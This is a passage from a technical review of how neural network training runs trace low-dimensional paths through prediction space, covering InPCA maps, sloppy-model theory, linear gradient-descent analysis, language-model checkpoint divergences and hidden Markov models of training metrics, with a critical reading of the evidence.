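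The shortest path is far from all the runs in the middle of training. Along it, the network would become more confident about every image at the same rate. Real networks probably learn easy images first and confusing ones later, which takes them away from the shortest path. Mao and colleagues explain the manifold's low dimension by this learning order, the common starting point, and the structure of the data. They later found in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) that linear networks sweep out a similar manifold.

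### Architecture, optimizer, size and starting point

Architecture affected the path more than any other setting. When Mao and colleagues clustered the runs that reached zero training error, the convolutional networks formed one broad group, and the fully connected networks and vision transformers formed another. Within each group, models with equal progress were about 0.1 apart on average, less than a tenth of the distance from ignorance to truth.

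The optimizer had the second-largest effect. Among convolutional networks, runs with Adam were more like one another than runs with the other two optimizers, both forms of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Learning rate, weight decay and the random seed had little effect. Models that differed only in their initial weights were typically about 0.05 from their average at the same progress.

The large residual network has 43.9 million weights, nearly 150 times as many as the small one, but both followed similar paths. The large one made more progress for the same number of updates, as did the larger of the two residual networks on ImageNet. Mao and colleagues suggest that small networks might match large ones with better training methods. The shared path is only weak evidence for this, because both networks fitted the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly, with median errors of 0.0% and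 0.6%, but had median test errors of 9.6% and 17.6%.

In the most surprising experiment, Mao and colleagues started a convolutional network far from ignorance by training it to fit random labels on the training images. They then continued training with the correct labels, and did this for three sets of random labels and ten initializations. The networks passed within 0.1 to 0.5 of ignorance, although the shortest path from such a starting point to truth never comes closer than 0.83. Most came within 0.15 of models that had started normally, typically after fewer than three epochs and at a progress of about 0.27.

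This convergence shows that networks don't have to start at the same point to follow the same path, at least for the one architecture and optimizer tested. The convergence was less complete on the test images, where the networks approached the ordinary path in the middle of training, then moved away again and ended with higher test errors. Their early training on random labels had a lasting effect that was hard to see in their predictions on the training images.

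### How far the paths really coincide

Some runs left the manifold. Mao and colleagues looked at checkpoints at a distance of more than 2 from truth, or a loss above 4. Since ignorance has a loss of 2.3, these models were confidently wrong. Early in training, they came mainly from SGD with large batches, and later mainly from Adam. Another 1,500 or so checkpoints were near ignorance on the map and had a 90% error rate, no better than guessing, but their predictions were far from uniform. These made up 1% of all checkpoints but came from 370 runs, or 16% of the total. Over half of the networks that deviated from the manifold eventually reached zero training error.

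The paths were more distinct on test images. This is expected because training pushes all networks towards the same answers on the training images but does not directly constrain their answers on test images. Well-trained networks ended within 0.02 of truth on the training images but as far as 0.58 from it on the test images. Fully connected networks and vision transformers also split into two branches, depending on whether they were trained with random crops and flips. An analyst who saw only the training predictions could miss this split. Networks of the same architecture still tended to make similar mistakes.

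The figure of 63% for test images also depends on how one measures a good fit. Explained stress squares the errors in the centred table, so the largest entries dominate. Mao and colleagues also used a measure that adds up the absolute errors in the original distances:

explained pairwise distances = 1 − Σᵢⱼ |Dᵢⱼ − ‖Xᵢ − Xⱼ‖²| / Σᵢⱼ Dᵢⱼ

Here ‖Xᵢ − Xⱼ‖² is the squared distance on the map, with time-like coordinates counted negatively. By this measure, ten dimensions preserved only 56% of the distances between test predictions. The figure was 52% when Mao and colleagues placed the test predictions in coordinates computed from the training images. The small gap is good evidence that networks that differ on training images differ in related ways on test images. Both maps still lose nearly half of the distance, even though they have three times as many dimensions as the published plots.

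An embedding that explains more variance can still distort distances. Ordinary PCA of the class probabilities explained 91% of the variance in three dimensions on the training images, but it exaggerated the differences between architectures and placed the shortest path closer to the runs than it is in the full prediction space. Mao and colleagues therefore compare runs using distances in the full space.

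The average over images can also hide disagreement. Suppose two networks make identical predictions on 98% of the images and almost opposite ones on the other 2%, which would be 1,000 images on CIFAR-10. If the overlap on each of those images is 0.007, which corresponds to a distance of about 5, the average distance is 0.02 × 5 = 0.1. Typical runs in one of the broad groups are about that far apart. The same problem limits what can be concluded from the finding that maps computed from 500 random training images looked much like the original. A random sample preserves the average but may contain few examples of a rare kind of image on which the networks differ.

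### Weights and mechanisms

Networks can follow a shared path in prediction space without sharing one in weight space. Mao and colleagues found that a few principal components could not explain the weight trajectories of networks with the same configuration but different initial weights. The share of variance in the leading components fell in proportion to the number of initializations, as expected if each run moved in its own directions. Differences in the order of units may be part of the reason, but the result does not show that the runs would coincide if the units were matched.

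The result also does not show that the networks work in the same way inside. A fully connected network and a vision transformer can give an image the same probabilities through quite different computations. Even two networks with identical predictions on every training image may have learned different rules. The difference would show only on inputs where the rules disagree, as ridge regression and dMMSE do on new tasks.

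### From image classifiers to language models

*Density Estimation with LLMs* (Liu, Boullé and colleagues, 2024) applied InPCA to how trained language models learn from a prompt while their weights stay fixed. It gave models such as LLaMA-2, Gemma and Mistral up to 200 random numbers from an unknown distribution and recorded their predicted probabilities for the next number. Each point on the resulting path corresponds to a different prompt length. The models followed similar paths, and two dimensions captured about 90% of the variation in Hellinger distance. The experiment did not test whether the models also followed similar paths during training.

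*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) is the closest counterpart for training itself. It represents each checkpoint as a list of the log-probabilities the checkpoint gives to 10,000 fixed texts, a method introduced in *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues, 2025). Once the table of these lists is centred by both text and model, the squared distance between two rows estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. These are ordinary squared distances, so PCA applies and there are no time-like axes.

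Kishino and colleagues analysed Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, including several seeds of the smallest. The table gives median KL divergences in bits per byte of text. For comparison, they estimate that the text contains about 0.71 bits of information per byte.

| Models compared | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, last 50,000 steps | 0.011 |
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, first 50,000 steps after warm-up | 0.067 |
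| Final checkpoints, different seeds | 0.12 |
| Final checkpoints, different sizes | 0.48 |

In a joint PCA, the paths of models of different sizes overlapped in the leading components and separated in later ones, such as the 11th and 12th. This resembles the result for image classifiers, but the Pythia models of different sizes saw the same data in the same order, so their runs varied much less than Mao and colleagues'. The leading components may also mostly reflect the start of training. In the first 1,430 steps, the divergence between successive saved checkpoints was usually above 10 bits per byte, about a thousand times its values late in training. Kishino and colleagues also left out two of the nine additional seeds because their training loss had spiked. The final models from those two runs were much further from the others, so not every seed led to a similar model.

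In their clearest result, late in training (steps 120,000 to 130,000), the squared distance of the weights from their starting point grew roughly in proportion to time, as in a random walk. The squared distance of the outputs grew only as time to the power 0.15 to 0.33, depending on model size. At a typical power of 0.2, going from 1,000 to 10,000 steps multiplies the outputs' squared distance by only 1.6, compared with about 10 for the weights.

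Kishino and colleagues suggest that the path of the weights folds up tightly when mapped to outputs, because many settings of the weights give the same predictions. Independent noise in each checkpoint's outputs could produce similar numbers, because it would separate even neighbouring checkpoints, and slow drift would add little to that distance. A noise contribution 14 times as large as the drift over 1,000 steps would also give a ratio of 1.6. Under either explanation, the outputs had largely settled while the weights kept moving, so distance travelled in weight space is a poor guide to how much a model's predictions are still changing.

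## Why the manifold has few dimensions

Thousands of image classifiers with different architectures and settings followed much the same low-dimensional path through prediction space. The cause could be the optimizer, the architecture, the task and its data, or the distance measure. The evidence points mainly to three things the runs shared: nearly uniform predictions at the start, the same target, and images that vary far more in some directions than in others.

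### The optimizer and the shortest path

Mao and colleagues doubt that gradient-based training is the direct cause, because the shortest path from ignorance to truth also fits well in the first few dimensions of their map. Natural gradient descent follows that path because it corrects each step for how strongly the weights affect the predictions, but first-order methods, which use only the gradient, do not generally follow it.

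This is weak evidence, because the shortest path would look simple in any case. With C classes, every image starts at the same angle from truth, θ = arccos(1/√C). After a fraction s of the path, the class probabilities p of every image satisfy

√p = [sin((1 − s)θ) √p₀ + sin(sθ) √p\*] / sin θ,

where p₀ is ignorance and p\* is truth. The coefficients are the same for all images, so in these square-root coordinates the path is an arc in a single plane, whether there are 10 images or 50,000. Most runs lead from near ignorance towards truth, so a map that fits them should fit the arc too.

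A first-order method can follow the arc. Suppose every image has its own ten class scores, all zero at first, and shares no weights with other images. Gradient descent then raises the correct class's score at the same rate for every image and keeps the other nine equal, so the predictions follow the shortest path exactly. Real networks leave this path because their images share weights, so a step that improves one prediction also changes others. The experiment used only first-order methods, so it did not test other kinds of optimizer.

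### Sloppy models and hyper-ribbons

An architecture could keep the path simple if it allowed only a narrow range of predictions. Many scientific models have this property. A model is "sloppy" if a few combinations of its parameters strongly affect its predictions and each further combination matters less than the one before by a roughly constant factor. In models of protein networks, some parameters can vary by many orders of magnitude with little effect on the fit to the data.

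The set of all predictions that a sloppy model can make is typically a hyper-ribbon. *Comparing analytic and data-driven approaches to parameter identifiability* (2024), a study of power systems, describes this shape as having a long direction, a narrower width, an even narrower height, and so on in further dimensions. For example, a model might predict with functions of the form a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + …, for x between −1 and 1, with each aₖ at most 2⁻ᵏ in size. The x¹⁰ term can change a prediction by at most 0.001. Even on a thousand inputs, the predictions therefore vary noticeably in only about ten directions.

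Hayden, Alemi and Sethna reported such a hierarchy of widths for two kinds of network trained on handwritten digits (*Geometrical structure of Neural Networks*). Mao and colleagues reject limited flexibility as the explanation for the ribbon in deep classifiers, because these networks can fit even random labels. If the networks can make almost any set of predictions, a ribbon must arise because training visits only part of prediction space.

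Depth is not necessary either, since linear networks traced a similar manifold even though they could not fit the data perfectly. A map computed from the linear networks alone preserved the distances among all the networks about as well as a map computed from all the networks.

Data can also be sloppy, in that the variance of photographs, text and bird recordings falls steeply from one principal direction to the next. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (2015) argued that the thing to explain was why handwritten digits themselves lie on a hyper-ribbon. Chaudhari, Yang and Mao, in *The Role of Data in the Sloppiness of Deep Networks*, found that networks trained on sloppy data had sloppy sensitivities to their weights, while networks trained on non-sloppy artificial data did not. Yang, Mao and Chaudhari (2022), in *Does the Data Induce Capacity Control in Deep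 Learning?*, bounded the sum of these sensitivities by a multiple of the total variation in the inputs. A bound on the sum does not show how quickly the individual values fall, and neither result gives the number of dimensions of a training path.

### Gradient descent with a strong and a weak direction

To count them, Mao and colleagues analysed linear regression in 2025. The model predicts w · x, and rₜ is the list of its errors on n examples at step t. Gradient descent with learning rate α gives

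rₜ₊₁ = (I − αK) rₜ, with Kᵢⱼ = xᵢ · xⱼ / n.

The error along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ is multiplied by 1 − αλ at every step. The eigenvalues of K measure how much the inputs vary in each direction, so the model learns high-variance directions first.

Suppose the inputs have two uncorrelated features with variances 1 and 0.01. Both true weights are 1, both initial weights are 0, and the learning rate is 0.5. The error in the high-variance feature's weight halves at every step, while the error in the other weight shrinks by 0.5%.

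| Step | Typical error from strong feature | Typical error from weak feature | Weak feature's share of squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0995 | 4% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.0985 | 38% |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.0980 | 71% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.0951 | Nearly 100% |
| 138 | Practically 0 | 0.050 | 100% |

From step 4 onward, most of the remaining error is along the weak direction, but this direction takes much longer to affect the shape of the path. With a checkpoint at every step, the second principal component explains 0.9% of the variance after 100 steps, 9% after 300 and 30% after 1,000.

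The squared error falls by 99% in the first ten steps and then takes about 70 steps to halve. This looks like two stages, although the same equation applies throughout. *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* (2026) argues more generally that a continuous process can appear to change sharply because it has a wide range of learning speeds.

### When the linear model stays low-dimensional

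For the full analysis, Mao and colleagues assume that each eigenvalue of K is e⁻ᶜ times the one before, so a larger c means sloppier data. The true and initial weights are random, with variances σ\*² and σ_w², and there are more input features than examples. The learning rate is below 1/λ₁, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue. With many random starts and T steps, the covariance matrix of all the errors is

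P(T) = (1/T) Σₜ Aᵗ(σ_w²K + yyᵀ)Aᵗ − (Āy)(Āy)ᵀ,

where A = I − αK, y is the list of right answers, and Ā is the average of Aᵗ over the run. The yyᵀ term describes the movement towards the answers that all runs share. The σ_w²K term describes the differences between runs that come from their initial weights. The subtraction centres the data.

The shared movement needs few dimensions because it consists of exponential decay curves, which resemble one another even when their rates differ. If the inputs vary equally in every direction, all the errors shrink at the same rate and the shared path is a straight line. Sloppier data can therefore add dimensions to this part. For 50 examples and c = 0.2, the proof guarantees that the 11th eigenvalue of this part is at most 6% of the first and the 21st at most 0.1%. The corresponding figures for a random walk are 0.8% and 0.2%, so the guarantee alone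 hardly distinguishes the shared movement from a random walk. In the numerical checks, the eigenvalues typically fell about twice as fast as the bound requires.

Sloppy data help limit the number of directions in which runs differ. A direction with eigenvalue λ contributes fully only once 2αTλ exceeds about 1, which gives roughly 1 + ln(2αT)/c active directions. For αT = 1,000, this is 16 directions if c = 0.5 but 77 if c = 0.1. Training ten times longer adds about five or 23 directions, respectively. The active directions all contribute similar amounts because errors in directions with smaller eigenvalues start smaller but last longer.

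For the leading components, before centring, the two parts combine into the bound

λᵢ/λ₁ ≤ 4ρ^−(i−1) + σ_w²/(α‖y‖²),

where the λ's are now eigenvalues of the covariance matrix and ρ > 1 depends on the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of K. The second term is a floor set by the initial weights. With c = 0.2, σ\*² = 2, σ_w² = 0.1 and a learning rate near 1, the floor is about 0.9%. If the initial weights vary as much as the true ones, it rises to 18%. Low dimension is therefore guaranteed only when the answers are large compared with the initial predictions, or when training is too short for many weak directions to become active. Even a low floor limits each component separately, and many small components can add up.

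Mao and colleagues also varied the settings and counted the dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance. The number generally rose with longer training, flatter spectra and larger initial weights. Fewer than three dimensions were enough in a continuous region where the true weights were at least about nine times as large as the initial ones. The trend was uneven when the initial weights were small, and more dimensions were needed along a ridge where log T was proportional to c.

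In simulations with 50 examples and 100 features, the shared movement accounted for the largest eigenvalues and the initial weights for the smallest. The bound reproduced the spectrum's overall shape: a steep fall, a plateau and another fall. But the bound weakens as the dataset grows, because the smallest eigenvalue becomes tiny. With 50,000 examples and c = 0.2, it is uninformative for the first 2,000 components. Training would make little progress along weak directions in a run of ordinary length, so the actual number of dimensions could still be small, but the theorem does not prove this.

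The linear model is also a better test of the optimizer than the shortest path. Newton's method shrinks the error in every direction at the same rate, so each run is a straight line, and the differences between runs keep the steep spectrum of the data. Runs trained with gradient descent span more dimensions than this because error in the weak directions persists, so gradient descent cannot be why the linear model has few dimensions.

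### Sloppy data or a common start

Mao and colleagues describe the task's intrinsic low dimension as the cause, but their earlier experiments fit a broader explanation. They trained 160 small classifiers on artificial inputs with 200 features, labelled by another network. The paths were low-dimensional whether or not the inputs were sloppy, though the explained stress was slightly lower for sloppier inputs. Ten dimensions explained 87% of the stress according to the paper's main text, but 99% according to an appendix.

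The manifold also stayed low-dimensional when networks started far from ignorance. Ten dimensions explained 85% of the stress when networks started from ten distant points. On CIFAR-10, three dimensions explained more than 87% for the networks that had first learned random labels. The 2025 analysis cites the earlier work as showing that distant starts do not give a low-dimensional hyper-ribbon, which contradicts what the earlier paper says. The experiments do support the weaker claim that a common start concentrates more of the stress in the first few dimensions.

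Another result matches the linear model well. At the start of training and after 0.5% of it, the predictions of 200 networks with distant starting points did not lie on a low-dimensional manifold, although their full training paths did. The low dimension came from movement the runs shared, while their differences at any one moment were spread over many more directions.

Training only on random labels also gave low-dimensional paths, so the paths can be low-dimensional even when the labels contain no learnable pattern. In the linear model, any fixed target produces a set of decay curves.

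### From linear models to deep networks

The error equation also holds for kernel machines, which replace the dot products in K with another measure of similarity. It holds approximately for a neural network if K measures the similarity between gradients of the network's outputs with respect to its weights, but only while those gradients stay nearly fixed. In deep networks they usually change during training, so the initial spectrum of K cannot determine the whole path.

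*Mode Dynamics* (Honarvar, 2026) measured this change in small networks that learned a sine curve. Honarvar split the weight updates into modes, which are fixed directions of movement, and calculated how each mode affected the outputs. At epoch 20,000, ten modes reproduced the learned function with an average R² of 0.998. When Honarvar held each mode's effect at its initial value, the reconstruction steadily worsened.

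Even the complete initial spectrum may not determine a learner's loss history. *Spectral Indistinguishability and Learning-Curve Identifiability in Quadratic Networks* (2026) constructs two learners with matching initial spectra but different loss histories.

Linear theory predicts that networks learn high-variance directions first, but this order holds better in some architectures than in others. *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias* (2025) tested the prediction in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. Fully connected networks learned in the predicted order, but a convolutional network had different learning dynamics.

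Honarvar's experiments also suggest that the number of dimensions depends partly on the task. In 675 small transformers, all of which fitted their training data perfectly, the effective number of modes averaged 3.8 for copying a token, 11 for continuing a repeated sequence and 13 for memorizing random labels. The ranges for the last two tasks overlapped, and both numbers grew with sequence length and vocabulary size. These are modes of the weight updates, weighted by their effects on outputs, so their number does not directly give the dimension of a path in prediction space.

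A different explanation starts from the weights. *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (2026) shows that gradient descent changes each layer of certain networks mostly within a small subspace. This could help explain why a single run follows a low-dimensional path, but it does not explain why many runs share a manifold, because the subspace depends on the initial weights.

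### Different tasks and training methods

*A Picture of the Space of Typical Learnable Tasks* (Ramesh, Mao and colleagues, 2022) varied the task. The researchers trained networks on six selections of ImageNet classes, with five seeds each. To compare the networks on all 1,000 classes, they kept each network's internal features and rebuilt its last layer from the average features of each class. Three dimensions explained 80% of the stress. Networks trained only on dogs made 63% as much progress on all of ImageNet as networks trained on all of it, and networks trained on a random third of the classes made 92% as much. Training on different tasks can therefore take networks through similar predictions, though rebuilding every last layer by the same rule may add to the similarity.

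The training method also matters, so sloppy data do not guarantee a simple path. Ramesh and colleagues compared ordinary training with episodic meta-learning on the same CIFAR-10 images. In episodic meta-learning, the network must distinguish only a few of the classes in each batch. With two classes per batch, the path was about 40 times as long as in ordinary training. Three dimensions explained only 41% of the stress in a map of both methods, because the episodic runs fluctuated in many other directions. Similarly, in the linear model, noise from small batches raises the lower bound on the eigenvalues.

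### The choice of distance

A poorly chosen distance can hide a low-dimensional path, as the Hellinger distance does on large datasets. The Bhattacharyya distance avoids this problem but violates the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour cannot be shorter than the direct route. Ramesh and colleagues speculate that a distance must break this rule to reveal the low-dimensional structure.

Results from ordinary PCA are evidence against that idea. PCA uses distances that obey the triangle inequality, yet three components explained most of the variance in class probabilities on the training images, and Mao and colleagues found that they explained 86% on the test images. In smaller experiments, a symmetrized KL divergence gave slightly higher explained stress than the Bhattacharyya distance. The low dimension therefore does not depend on one particular distance.

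## Hidden Markov models of training metrics

A hidden Markov model (HMM) represents a run as a sequence of labels, such as 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, whereas PCA and InPCA represent it as a curve. The label sequence is easy to compare with those of other runs. Hu and colleagues fitted HMMs to groups of runs that differed only in random seed, to see whether slow runs take a different route from fast ones. Others, including van der Wal and colleagues, have since applied the method to language models.

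In 2016, Krakovna and Doshi-Velez fitted an HMM to the internal activity of a trained network as it processed text, and found states that matched features such as punctuation and indentation, according to *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026). Hu and colleagues later applied HMMs to the training process.

### A two-state example

An HMM consists of the probability of starting in each hidden state, the probability of moving from each state to every other state, and a distribution of measurements for each state.

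Suppose the only measurement is the L₂ norm of the weights, rescaled so that its average is zero. State A produces values around 1 and state B produces values around −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. Every run starts in A. At each new checkpoint, the run stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches.

Tracking the hidden state takes two calculations per checkpoint. If the probability of A was p at the last checkpoint, it is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) at the current one before the new measurement is taken into account. The new measurement z then multiplies the odds of A against B by e²ᶻ, the ratio of the two bell curves at z. At checkpoint 2 in the table, the odds start at 9 to 1, and a measurement of −0.3 reduces them to 4.9 to 1, a probability of 0.83.

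| Checkpoint | Measurement | Probability of A so far | Nearest average | Most likely sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 | A | A |
| 2 | −0.3 | 0.83 | B | A |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.94 | A | A |
| 4 | −1.0 | 0.44 | B | B |
| 5 | −0.9 | 0.12 | B | B |

Simple clustering methods such as k-means ignore the order of the checkpoints and assign each to the cluster with the nearest average, which puts checkpoint 2 in state B. In the HMM, that assignment would require two extra switches between states, and the sequence A, A, A, B, B is 44 times as probable as A, B, A, B, B. The Viterbi algorithm finds the most likely sequence without scoring every possible one.

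The analyst has to estimate the averages, spreads and switching probabilities from the runs. The usual method, the Baum–Welch algorithm, starts with a guess and repeats two steps. It first computes how probable each state is at each checkpoint under the current guess, then recalculates the averages, spreads and switching probabilities using the state probabilities as weights. No round makes the fit worse, but the algorithm can settle on a local optimum, so the result depends on the starting guess. The Python library hmmlearn either draws this guess at random or computes it from the data. A brain-imaging paper, *Two dissociable axes of brain hierarchical dynamics track universal and population-specific effects* (2026), dealt with this dependence by fitting its final model from 30 random starts and keeping the best fit.

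### From checkpoints to a training map

Hu and colleagues compute 14 metrics for each checkpoint. Nine describe how the weights and biases are spread out: the L₁ norm, the L₂ norm, their ratio, and the separate means, medians and variances of the weights and biases. The other five describe what each layer's weight matrix does to its input: the matrix's trace (the sum of its diagonal), its largest singular value, the ratio of those two, and the mean and variance of its singular values. The metrics leave out embeddings and normalization layers.

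Except for the two that involve the trace, these metrics don't change when the units in a layer are reordered, which makes them suitable for comparing seeds. None of the metrics is calculated from the training data, the network's outputs or the loss, so any match between states and changes in the loss is more informative.

Hu and colleagues then standardize each metric to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, using up to the first 1,000 checkpoints. They do this separately for every run, so the standardized values depend partly on when a change happens. Suppose two runs of 100 checkpoints both have a weight norm of 10 before they generalize and 6 afterwards. If the first generalizes after checkpoint 20, its standardized norm is 2.0 before and −0.5 after. If the second generalizes after checkpoint 60, the values are 0.8 and −1.2. An HMM could therefore put the two runs in different states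 even though their weights had the same norms.

Each hidden state k has a normal distribution over the 14 metrics, with a list of averages μₖ and a covariance matrix Σₖ that records how the metrics vary together. A model with six states has 749 free parameters, 630 of them in the covariance matrices. To choose the number of states, Hu and colleagues hold out a fifth of the runs and pick the model with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC) on them:

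BIC = p ln n − 2 ln L,

where p is the number of parameters, n the number of observations and L the probability that the model gives to the data. The first term penalizes extra states. The chosen models had between three and six.

A training map is a diagram of the fitted model, with a node for each state and an arrow for each transition that at least one run made. The label on an arrow from state j to state k lists the differences between the two states' averages, μₖ − μⱼ, for the three metrics with the most influence on the model's assignment to state k. Influence is the absolute value of

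Σₖ⁻¹(μₖ − z) − Σₕ P(h) Σₕ⁻¹(μₕ − z),

where the second term adds up over all states h, and P(h) is the current probability of each. This is the derivative of the log-probability of state k with respect to the measurements z. In the two-state example, the influence on state B is twice the probability of A, or 0.88 at checkpoint 4 and 0.24 at checkpoint 5. The metric matters most while the state is still in doubt.

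The first version of the paper ranked metrics by the diagonal of Σₖ⁻¹ alone. A reader, Nguyen Hung Quang, pointed out the error and, with Khoa Doan, suggested the current formula. The correction changed which metrics appear on the arrows but not the routes or the regression results.

### States from a smooth run

Hu and colleagues trained 40 copies of ResNet18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. All 40 runs went through the same five states in the same order, so the map was a single line. The map was also a single line, with six states, for 40 small networks trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The norms rose at every reported transition.

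A hidden Markov model that passes through its states in a line is weak evidence that training has stages. Each state has a fixed average for each metric, so the model can only represent steady drift by cutting it into pieces. If a standardized metric rises in a straight line and the model cuts it into five equal pieces, the averages of neighbouring pieces are 0.69 standard deviations apart. In the CIFAR-100 map, the L₂ norm rose by 0.76, 0.80 and 0.72 at the last three transitions. With six pieces the spacing is 0.58, and the norm rose by 0.62, 0.69 and 0.46 at the three transitions reported for MNIST. Both maps are about what one would expect from training runs without stages.

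BIC doesn't prevent this. When a model is fitted and scored on the same run, and the run is a single metric rising in a straight line over 1,000 checkpoints, BIC is lowest at about 11 states. Saving checkpoints twice as often raises that to about 15, because the formula treats every checkpoint as new evidence. With 14 metrics that rise together, apart from a little jitter, BIC is lowest at only two states, because each extra state adds more than 120 parameters.

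Hu and colleagues made a similar comparison on real runs. An HMM of the L₂ norm alone needed 10 states for CIFAR-100 and 11 for MNIST, while an HMM of all 14 metrics needed 5 and 6. They consider the smaller number an advantage because it makes each state easier to interpret. That is reasonable, but the difference means that the number of states depends on the choice of metrics as well as on the training run.

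States are more convincing when they coincide with an event that the metrics don't include. *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* (Hu, Jain et al., 2025) fitted an HMM to the training metrics of a transformer learning modular addition. The three states roughly matched memorization of the training data, generalization and final convergence, although the HMM was not given the losses.

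### Three routes to modular addition

The first forked map came from the 40 small transformers trained on addition modulo 113. Each had one layer and no layer normalization (a step that rescales a layer's activations to a standard size), and was trained on 30% of the possible sums. All the runs started in state 1, where they memorized the training data, and reached a low loss in state 3. The table gives their first move out of state 1 and the average epoch at which they passed 90% accuracy on new sums.

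| First move | Route to low loss | Runs | Change in L₂ norm on first move | Average convergence epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 3 | 1 → 3 | 2 | −1.68 | 1,810 |
| 1 → 2 | 1 → 2 → 3 | 34 | −0.59 | 2,950 |
| 1 → 5 | 1 → 5 → 2 → 3 | 4 | −2.08 | 5,450 |

The fastest runs had an intermediate drop in the norm, which Hu and colleagues call "just-right". They suggest that when a network generalizes depends on how quickly the norm drops after memorization. This fits an earlier idea that networks generalize when their weight norm reaches a particular range.

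The numbers are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Each change is the difference between two states' averages, so any run that goes from state 1 to state 3 has a total nominal fall of 1.68, whichever route it takes. The 34 runs that went through state 2 fell by 0.59 and then by another 1.09. State 2 may be an intermediate point that the two fastest runs passed through too quickly for it to register. If so, the map separates fast runs from slow ones but doesn't explain why they differ.

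The four slowest runs are harder to explain this way, because their norm fell too far and then rose by 1.49 before falling again. This could be a real difference in how they trained, or it could come partly from standardizing each run separately, since these runs generalized much later than the others. Plotting the raw norms for the three groups would settle the question.

There is independent evidence that the weight norm affects grokking. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which Liu, Michaud and Tegmark changed the norm directly. Holding the weights at a fixed norm largely removed the delay in generalization, and choosing an unfavourable norm created a delay in other tasks. These experiments don't show that training has to pass through particular states.

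In the sparse parity task, the answer depends on only 3 of 40 input bits, and a small network has to learn which. The map again has two routes, but 39 of the 40 runs took the same one. They went from the starting state to state 0, with a small rise in the L₂ norm, and then to state 5. The other run went straight to state 5, with a small fall in the norm. Hu and colleagues describe the two routes as slow and fast, but only one run took the fast route, so its lower norm could be a coincidence.

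Rare routes are easy to miss with only a few seeds. A researcher who trained just five of the modular addition networks would have a 76% chance of missing both of the two fastest, which supports the paper's advice to use many seeds.

### Making and removing forks

So far, the tasks with grokking had forks and the image tasks did not. Hu and colleagues changed the networks to test whether the tasks themselves were responsible.

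Without batch normalization and residual connections, ResNet18's training runs on CIFAR-100 forked at the start. Both features make training more stable. Batch normalization rescales activations using the statistics of each batch, and residual connections let a signal skip over layers. In 29 runs, the model moved from state 3 to state 2, with slightly lower norms, and converged at step 3,530 on average. In 12 runs, it moved from state 3 to state 1, with higher norms, and converged at step 7,260 on average. The counts overlap because a run could go to state 1, return to state 3 and then move to state 2.

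The slower average, which Hu and colleagues give as 7,260 ± 3,010, is uncertain. The gap between the routes is only 1.2 standard errors if 3,010 is a standard error, but more than four, and hard to attribute to chance, if it is the standard deviation of the 12 runs. The stripped-down networks also had to reach only 40% accuracy to count as converged, compared with 60% for the ordinary ones.

Conversely, for modular addition, Hu and colleagues restored layer normalization and cut the batch size from 2,048 examples to 256. The forks disappeared, leaving three states in a line, and the networks converged about 30 times faster. The networks still memorized in the first state and generalized in the second.

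Part of that speed-up may come from how training time was measured. With 3,831 training examples, an epoch contains 2 updates at the larger batch size and 15 at the smaller one. If the factor of 30 refers to epochs, the unit used for the earlier modular addition results, the speed-up in updates is only about a factor of 4. The experiment also changed normalization and batch size together, so it cannot separate their effects.

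These experiments show that the task alone doesn't determine whether runs fork, because the same task gave both kinds of map. Other work finds that the effect of the seed on grokking depends on the settings. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) ran five seeds for each of ten configurations. The spread in grokking times was typically 8% of their average, and reached 18% close to the settings where grokking fails. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) controlled the grokking delay by scaling the weights, and found slightly more variation between seeds when the delay was longer. It also found much less variation in modular addition than in a physics task, though the two tasks used different networks.

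### Detour states and the regression

To connect the routes with the speed of training, Hu and colleagues reduce each run to a "bag of states", the share of its checkpoints spent in each state:

P̂(k) = (number of checkpoints in state k) / (total number of checkpoints)

A run with the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 has shares of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. A linear regression then relates these shares to the convergence time, the first point at which accuracy on new examples passes a threshold. A state is a detour state if it meets two conditions:

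- Some runs converge without visiting it.
- Its coefficient in the regression is positive, so that more time in the state goes with later convergence.

The detour states were states 2 and 5 in modular addition, state 0 in sparse parities, and state 1 in the altered CIFAR-100 networks. A map without forks has no detour states, because every run visits every state.

The table gives R², the fraction of the variation in convergence time that the regression accounts for. Dissimilarity is the average distance between the shares of two runs.

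| Task | Forked map | Dissimilarity | R² | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | Yes | 0.496 | 0.977 | < 0.001 |
| Sparse parities | Yes | 0.183 | 0.961 | < 0.001 |
| CIFAR-100, altered network | Yes | 0.806 | 0.905 | < 0.001 |
| Modular addition, stabilized | No | 0.038 | 0.514 | < 0.001 |
| CIFAR-100 | No | 0.028 | 0.094 | 0.469 |
| MNIST | No | 0.063 | 0.049 | 0.611 |

The two lowest values are no better than chance, since five unrelated predictors would give an average R² of 0.13 with 40 runs. An earlier poster by Hu, Chen and colleagues, *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics*, reported an R² of 0.154 for MNIST, which was not significant either.

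### Why the high R² proves little

The shares are computed from the whole run, including the part after convergence, so they already contain much of the information about when the run converged. An R² of 0.977 therefore doesn't by itself show that a run's route nearly determines when it will converge. Suppose each run has 100 checkpoints and stays in state A until it generalizes, then moves to state B. A run that generalizes at checkpoint 30 has a share of 0.3 in A, and one that generalizes at checkpoint 70 has a share of 0.7. The regression fits perfectly, even though every run takes the same route and state A might have nothing to do with the delay.

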